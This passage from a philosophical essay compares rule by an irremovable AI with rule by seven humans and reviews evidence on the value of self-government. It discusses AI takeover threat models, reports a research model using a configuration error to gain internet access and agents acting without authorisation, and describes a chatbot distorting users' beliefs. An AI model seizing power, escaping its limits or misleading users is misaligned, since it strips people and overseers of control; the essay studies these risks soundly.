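The philosophers of equality object to the seven because the seven rank above everybody else. Human rulers can also be cruel. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over for itself. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He also expects people willing to seize power to be worse than average,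 with more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness), and thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge.

Davidson acknowledges that seizing power would also select for bad AIs, and that this could reverse the comparison. We know roughly how much people's values vary, but much less about what future AIs will value. Suppose we score how good each human's and each AI's values are. The scores follow a bell curve for each group, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so have an average score of about −2.4, and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average.

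Davidson thinks this overstates the danger. In his view, whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI that broke the law to take over might therefore still want good things for people. But he also worries that developers will increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward getting things done rather than being kind.

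Davidson wrote in January 2025 that the AIs of the time were "really nice and ethical". Since then, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These incidents cast doubt on AIs' respect for limits, though they don't show that AIs are cruel. In Davidson's account, respect for limits is much of what would keep AIs from seizing power.

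In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said that several people there had already concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Both sides are extrapolating, because history contains many human tyrants but no AI ruler to compare them with.

In the equal-welfare case, the seven treat people exactly as well as the AI does, but their attitudes could still differ. A landlord might keep his building in perfect repair because he despises his tenants and never wants to hear from them. The tenants could object to his contempt even though the heating always works. If the seven ruled with the same contempt, their subjects would have a complaint that the subjects of a machine without attitudes would not. But a committee can rule without contempt, so this difference depends on who the seven are.

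### Replacing the seven one at a time

Suppose the seven decide everything by majority vote, and as each one retires, an AI that governs equally well takes the seat. After three retirements, the remaining humans can still outvote the AIs. After four they can't, and after seven no human has any power. Humanity's influence shrinks along the way, but so does the number of people who rank above everyone else.

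Little else changes for the residents. They can't dismiss the government or change any line of the budget at any stage, so the complaints of Pettit, Rawls, and Lovett and Zuehl apply just as much after the seventh retirement as before the first.

Most of what is wrong with the contented country therefore seems to be an old wrong. Athenians had much the same complaint in 404 BC, when the Thirty Tyrants took control of their city, although those rulers were also murderous and lasted less than a year. AI matters to this part of the wrong mainly because it could let rulers stay in power without other people's help.

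The remaining choice is between two smaller evils. Humanity no longer directs its civilisation if the AI rules, while millions of people have seven human superiors if the committee does. Someone who cares most about equality will think the committee is worse. Anyone who thinks the AI is much worse probably either expects it to govern badly or cares a great deal that a human is in charge, even one they can't influence.

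### If AI systems have claims of their own

AI systems might one day be among the ruled as well. If some of them had a claim to share in government, rule by humans alone would itself be a kind of oligarchy. Adelstein's concern about digital minds without votes is a version of this argument.

On one plausible account, someone has a claim to a say in laws that affect her interests if she can form judgements about them and discuss them with others. Laws affect a dog's interests, but it can't discuss them, so lawmakers should consider its welfare without giving it a vote. Today's AI systems can discuss a budget at length, but nobody knows whether anything in it could be good or bad for them. A system with both interests and judgement would have much the same claim as a human adult, and the fact that it is a machine would not be enough to justify excluding it.

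AIs could have legal standing without having a vote, as most companies do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. If its AIs caused harm, a court could make the corporation pay, which would give the AIs a reason to be careful because they need resources to achieve their goals. The paper calls this reasoning purely pragmatic, since it works whether or not the AIs are conscious, but adds that consciousness would be another reason to treat them as legal persons.

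The paper also describes a problem that would make equal voting very difficult. One person, one vote is workable because each person has one body. In one example, an AI makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection, and it isn't clear whether there are then eighteen agents or still one. If each copy had a vote, an AI in a town of 10,000 human voters could win any election by making 10,001 copies of itself. Giving votes to algorithmic corporations would be easier to administer, but humans would own them, so rich people could gain votes by founding more. A separate chamber with a fixed number of seats would avoid both problems, though someone would have to decide how much power to give it.

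None of this would justify the irremovable AI. A claim to share in government is a claim to be one participant among others, and an irremovable ruler leaves the others no share. But the seven depend on AI soldiers and officials that can't refuse their orders. If those systems had interests and judgements of their own, the committee's rule could be considerably worse, because the seven would be dominating two populations and using one to control the other.

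### Who decides at the end of 2026

No AI governs a country, and a few companies make many of the main decisions about developing the most advanced systems. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, The Straits Times reports. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

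On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The companies agreed to monitor their models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside evaluator, and have a committee of board members oversee this work. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

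Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, carries no penalties, and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful, partly because the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. It also notes that each company may choose its own auditor.

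International arrangements are similarly weak. In November, Canada, France and several other countries signed a declaration with AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which promised early warnings and some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States and China have also discussed a system for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that it was not yet working in mid-November.

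Unlike the committee of seven, these executives still need engineers who can resign, and legislatures can still pass laws that bind them. According to the accord itself, its measures might one day become law. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the public has kept much of its capacity to decide but has so far made little use of it.

On 3 December, White House officials met the signatories to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The accord gives nobody the power to penalise a company that misses either date.

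## What experiments and observation show about the value of self-rule

The public may make so little use of its power over AI companies because most people don't mind who decides, as long as things go well. Several arguments about the contented country depend on whether most people mind who decides even when things go well. Stilz's is one of them, because she expects most people to object even to a benevolent annexation.

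Evidence can show whether people value deciding for its own sake, and whether losing collective control hurts them in ways their other losses don't explain, but it can't show that the loss is a wrong. A father who loved choosing his daughter's clothes may be hurt when she starts choosing her own, but she hasn't wronged him, because the choice was never his to keep. The stranger who napped in the house may have wronged its owner, even though the owner felt nothing.

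Nobody has observed a society like the contented country either. Researchers have studied students playing games for small sums, Swiss cantons with different rules on referendums, communities that colonial governments deprived of self-rule, and people's opinions of imaginary AI decision-makers. Each case only partly resembles the contented country.

### Giving up money to stay in charge

The cleanest evidence concerns one person's control over one decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) put students in Switzerland in charge of a project that could succeed or fail. Each student could keep control or hand it to a partner, and stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for the student to give it up. At that level of effort, the student should have found keeping control and giving it up equally attractive. Each option amounted to a gamble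 with known odds and prizes. The experimenters later offered the student the same two gambles, with nobody controlling a project, and asked how much money each gamble was worth to the student.

A participant who cared only about money would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, participants valued the gamble that came with giving up control about 17 per cent more than the one that came with keeping it. So they required a premium of about that size to give up control. Distrust of the partner can't explain this, because control passed to the partner only if the partner worked as hard as the participant had demanded.

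People in this experiment wanted control even when they knew the odds, which bears on the individualist's suggestion that unease about the contented country is only a lingering fear of bad results. But the participants were students playing for modest sums, and each had sole charge of a project, whereas a citizen shares control with millions of others. Groups may value control differently. In a later experiment of this kind, teams that agreed easily put much less value on keeping control than individuals did, and often no detectable value, while teams that argued put a very high value on it.

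### Rules that people choose and rules they are given

In *Institutions and Behavior*, a study of collective choice, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) put 276 undergraduates at Brown University into groups of four. The members of each group played ten rounds in changing pairs. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who didn't earned 40 each. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. A player therefore earned more by not cooperating, whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only 7 per cent of players were cooperating.

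The groups then voted on a rule that would fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner, reducing the 60 points to 48. Under the fine, a player could expect to earn more by cooperating only if she was about 94 per cent sure that her partner would cooperate too. Just over half the players voted for it. The computer then counted the votes in some groups and ignored them in others, where it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether their group's votes had counted.

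The experimenters compared players who had voted the same way, some in groups that voted for the fine and some in groups that had it imposed on them. Comparing the groups as a whole would be misleading, because a group that votes for the fine probably contains more people who were keen to cooperate anyway. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the first round under the fine.

| How the player had voted | The group's vote brought in the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
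|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The players in the first row all got the rule they wanted. In Kolodny's terms, the rule corresponded to their wishes whether or not their votes counted, but only those whose votes counted had any influence over it, and they were much more willing to cooperate. The experimenters checked whether this was because a successful vote reassures each player that others support the rule, and concluded that it didn't account for the difference.

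Players may also have resented casting a vote that the computer then ignored, which is different from never having a vote at all. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, devised a method that doesn't require anyone to cast a vote that won't count. They adjust the results from the democratic groups so that supporters and opponents of the rule have the same weight as in the whole population. About 53 per cent of the players whose votes counted had supported the fine, so the adjusted rate of cooperation is

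0.53 × 82 + 0.47 × 41 ≈ 63 per cent

compared with 50 per cent when the computer imposed the fine. By this measure voting added about 13 percentage points, not the 22 that the bottom row of the table suggests.

The same researchers then tried a different task, in which people added up sets of two-digit numbers for money. Some groups voted on whether to receive a flat fee or a payment for each correct answer, while the computer chose for others. Paying for each correct answer improved people's performance no more when they had voted for it than when the computer had chosen it. The researchers suggest that voting may matter only when each person's best choice depends on what others do. Many laws meet that condition, such as a law to save water in a drought, because a household has more reason to save water if its neighbours do too. A law that requires cyclists to wear helmets does not, because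 a helmet protects its wearer whatever other cyclists do.

The groups were also tiny. When four people are each equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote changes the result three times in eight, far more often than in any national election. The experimenters thought their findings would be most useful for villages and workplaces.

### Swiss referendums and Swiss happiness

Switzerland allows a larger-scale test because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. People in the more democratic cantons might be happier because they enjoy having a say, or because voters hold politicians to account and so get better schools and lower taxes. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) used more than 6,000 interviews to try to separate these explanations. They compared citizens with foreign residents, who use the same schools and roads but can't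 vote.

Suppose citizens rate their life satisfaction at 8.0 out of 10 in a canton with weak participation rights and 8.4 in one with strong rights, while foreigners give 7.5 and 7.6. Better government might explain the 0.1 that both groups gain. The other 0.3, which only citizens gain, would be the value of having a say. Frey and Stutzer found such an extra benefit for citizens. They also found that it came from having the right to take part rather than from using it, so people who rarely voted seemed to benefit too.

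They acknowledged that their method works only if cantons don't treat foreigners worse in other ways. A more serious problem is language. German-speaking cantons tend to have the strongest direct democracy, while French- and Italian-speaking ones rely more on elected representatives. If German-speaking Swiss people rate their happiness higher for some unrelated reason, referendums will seem to be the cause. Comparing Swiss citizens with foreigners doesn't solve this, because an immigrant from Portugal may not share the habits of the Swiss people around her.

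*Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues, 2008) used a different survey and found no robust relationship between direct democracy and life satisfaction, either after taking language into account or within each language group.

The number of interviews also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Another thousand interviews in Zurich would tell us more about its residents, but there would still be only 26 cantonal constitutions to compare. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, used a statistical method that allows for this and found no substantial effect of direct democracy on happiness. They found some evidence that people were more satisfied with how democracy worked in cantons that held more ballots, which suggests that using direct-democratic rights matters more for this satisfaction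 than merely having them. But they found very little evidence that satisfaction with democracy makes people more satisfied with their lives.

The Swiss studies therefore give little reason to believe that more self-government makes people happier. But every canton has an elected government, so the studies only compare degrees of self-government. Foreign residents are closer to the people of the contented country, because they live in a rich, well-run place and mostly can't vote on its laws. Many of them, though, chose to move there, can vote somewhere else, and can leave.

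Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter also mention research by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who found that most Americans didn't want a more direct voice in political decisions, though they did care how the government made those decisions. This might mean that many people would happily give up much of the practice of self-government. We can't infer how they would feel about losing the capacity for it, because nobody had asked them to give up the power to remove a government.

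### Groups that others control

Frank Kachanoff and other social psychologists have looked more directly at groups that have lost control. In 2019 they published four studies of collective autonomy, their term for a group's freedom to determine and practise its own identity. The four studies had nearly 1,700 participants. In one, they surveyed 411 people three times over four months. People who thought other groups were restricting their own group also tended to feel less in control of their own lives, and in turn had lower well-being.

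A survey of this kind can't rule out that unhappy people are quicker to notice restrictions, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, they asked 255 people to write about either a time when others had restricted their group's freedom or a time when others had not. Those who recalled a restriction felt less free and reported lower well-being afterwards. In a laboratory simulation with 389 people, members of restricted groups again reported less personal autonomy.

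These findings suggest that people can feel a restriction on their group as a restriction on themselves. But someone who recalls a time when others suppressed her language will probably also remember insults and lost jobs, and those memories could lower her mood even if the loss of collective control did not. A group's identity is also different from its government. The AI in the contented country could write the budget and still leave everyone's language, festivals and religion alone.

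Research on First Nations communities has looked at self-government itself. In 1998 the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde published a study of suicide in nearly 200 communities in British Columbia between 1987 and 1992. They recorded which of six features each community had, such as control of its own schools or health services, active land claims, and a measure of self-government. They treated these as signs that a community was keeping its culture alive. Youth suicide was rarer in communities with more of the six. The difference was largest for self-government, with about 18 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people in communities that had it and about 121 in those without it.

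It is hard to know how much of this difference self-government produced. Suicide is rare even where the rate is terribly high, so rates in small communities vary a great deal by chance. A community of 100 young people with a rate of 100 per 100,000 would expect one suicide every ten years and have about a 61 per cent chance of none in five years. The study's often-quoted finding that more than half the communities had no youth suicides is therefore not surprising in itself. The difference between 18 and 121 is harder to put down to chance, but it also depends on few deaths. Among 2,000 young people over five years, the lower rate means about two deaths and the higher rate about twelve, so two more deaths in one village would roughly double the lower rate.

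Confounding is a bigger concern than chance. Communities that won self-government may already have had more money, better leadership or stronger families, any of which could protect young people. Causation could also run the other way, since a community in mourning may find it harder to spend years negotiating with a government. Chandler and Lalonde later found a similar pattern in data up to 2000, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But the self-governing communities could have had the same advantages in both periods.

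### How legitimate people find decisions by AI

In all this research, the people who lost control lost it to other people, or to a laboratory computer choosing at random. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked in 2020 what people would think of an AI making political decisions. They showed each of 572 people in Germany one of three ways of deciding the European Union's budget: by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by politicians with an AI's advice.

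Participants thought citizens had the most say under the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide without AI. But they rated politicians advised by an AI about as highly as politicians without one, both for how decisions were made and for the expected results. They considered an AI deciding alone the least legitimate arrangement. These ratings measure perceived legitimacy, which may differ from a moral right to rule. Participants also had no assurance that the AI would govern well, so they may have rated it lower partly because they expected bad budgets.

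Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. In 2021 a survey by Spain's IE University found that 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Many of them may have been expressing their opinion of politicians. Replacing some members is also easier to accept than letting an AI set a whole budget alone, because the remaining human members can still outvote the algorithms.

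A 2025 experiment by Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr bears more directly on control. They described governments using AI in taxation, welfare and policing. When they told people only about the gains in efficiency, trust in the government rose, but people's sense that citizens were in control fell. When they also mentioned that officials might be unable to understand the AI's decisions, that citizens might be unable to challenge them, or that the government might come to depend on the system, both fell sharply.

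This suggests that people can like the results of AI government and still notice that they are losing control of it. The researchers warn that early successes could hide the longer-term risks from the public, as might happen in gradual disempowerment. But participants were reacting to short descriptions, and people who had enjoyed short hospital queues under such a government for ten years might answer differently.

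### One person and a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how people give up control to AI in their own lives. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which gave them access to the data but also an interest in the results. Two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

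The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her values. They usually couldn't see what users really valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers read no user's conversation without permission, and worked from summaries of similar conversations that the software had grouped.

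Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot assured users that strangers were following them or that they were prophets. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Some users, for instance, had the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it.

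The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent a message the chatbot had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

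The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. The researchers don't know why, but one possible reason is that different people were leaving feedback.

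The rates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. When the researchers checked the larger model against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human one. That isn't a demanding test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly labelled just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would come to 0.05 per cent, about two-thirds of the highest severe rate. The rates could also be too low, since the filter missed about a tenth of the conversations that human raters thought relevant.

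Even if the rates are accurate, they don't measure the loss of collective control. Sharma and colleagues point out that a prisoner can be empowered in their sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it. A resident of the contented country can be empowered in the same way. She may know that an AI writes the laws, dislike it, and say so in public, but she still can't change any part of the budget. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that his neighbours are spies is badly disempowered in their sense, but he and his fellow citizens can still vote the government out.

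Private distortions could add up to a public loss, depending partly on whether they push in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she has an AI write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her view, the council receives one misleading letter. If 5,000 residents use the same AI, and it tends to make each letter slightly more favourable to development, the council may conclude that the public wants something it doesn't. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a shared bias would accumulate across the letters, as a small nudge does across a million voters in Lazar's argument.

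The researchers suggest that people could also lose influence through their work, because those who rely heavily on AI may outcompete those who don't, even if what they produce no longer reflects their own values. A newspaper whose reporters let an AI decide what mattered in each story might publish faster than its rivals and drive them out of business. If this happened across the economy and culture, people would have less influence over both. To find out whether it is happening, one would have to study newspapers, firms and councils over time, not just a week of private conversations.

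### Whom the findings help

An individualist can accommodate almost any evidence that people mind losing control. If they would give up money to stay in charge, she can count the loss of control among each person's losses and ask for more compensation. In the equal-welfare case, people have already received that compensation. The experiment on decision rights is a bigger problem for Adelstein, who finds it plausible that taking part in democracy has only instrumental value, though he could reply that running a project alone is very different from voting. It is also a problem for Krook's claim that nothing can make up for lost autonomy, since the participants would give up control for a moderately better gamble. His defenders could reply that the control was trivial and that nobody had to give it up permanently.

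The experiment with the fine fits instrumentalism about democracy, because the same rule worked better after a vote. An AI that copied a democracy's laws word for word might get less cooperation and so produce worse results. But the experiment also fits Lovett and Zuehl's view. Players who had helped to make the rule behaved differently at once after the vote, while those who had opposed it behaved as they would have done anyway. The adding task gives Lovett and Zuehl less support, because people there had also chosen a rule together and doing so made no difference. They could reply that joint authorship can be good for people without making them work harder.

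If Frey and Stutzer's result had held up, it would have supported Margalit and Raz, who think the value of self-rule lies in having the option of political activity. The later Swiss studies take away most of that support. Pettit's test is whether people have reason to fear or defer to someone, not whether they feel unhappy, so these studies don't weaken his view, and a finding that Swiss voters were happier wouldn't have supported it much.

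The research on restricted groups and First Nations communities fits Stilz and Renzo's view that people have an interest in deciding things with others. An individualist would answer that Kachanoff's participants suffered because they felt less control over their own lives, which is a separate loss to each of them. She could add that colonial governments took First Nations' land, languages and children as well as their power to govern themselves. The evidence doesn't show how much harm the loss of self-government did by itself.

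The chatbot study gives opponents of a hand-over a reason not to treat people's approval as proof that an arrangement is good for them. Defenders can reply that some people may want to defer, and Sharma and colleagues accept that this could explain the high ratings.

Kolodny's account of inferiority implies that a machine is a less objectionable ruler than a few human beings. Starke and Lünich's findings seem to count against this, but their participants compared the AI with politicians whom voters can remove. To test Kolodny's view, researchers would have to describe the same good budget to everyone and vary only whether a human committee or an AI had set it, and whether the public could dismiss that committee or AI. If people objected about equally to both irremovable rulers and to neither of the removable ones, that would suggest they care more about losing control than about whether the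 ruler is human. An individualist could still say that the participants had not believed the budget would stay good.
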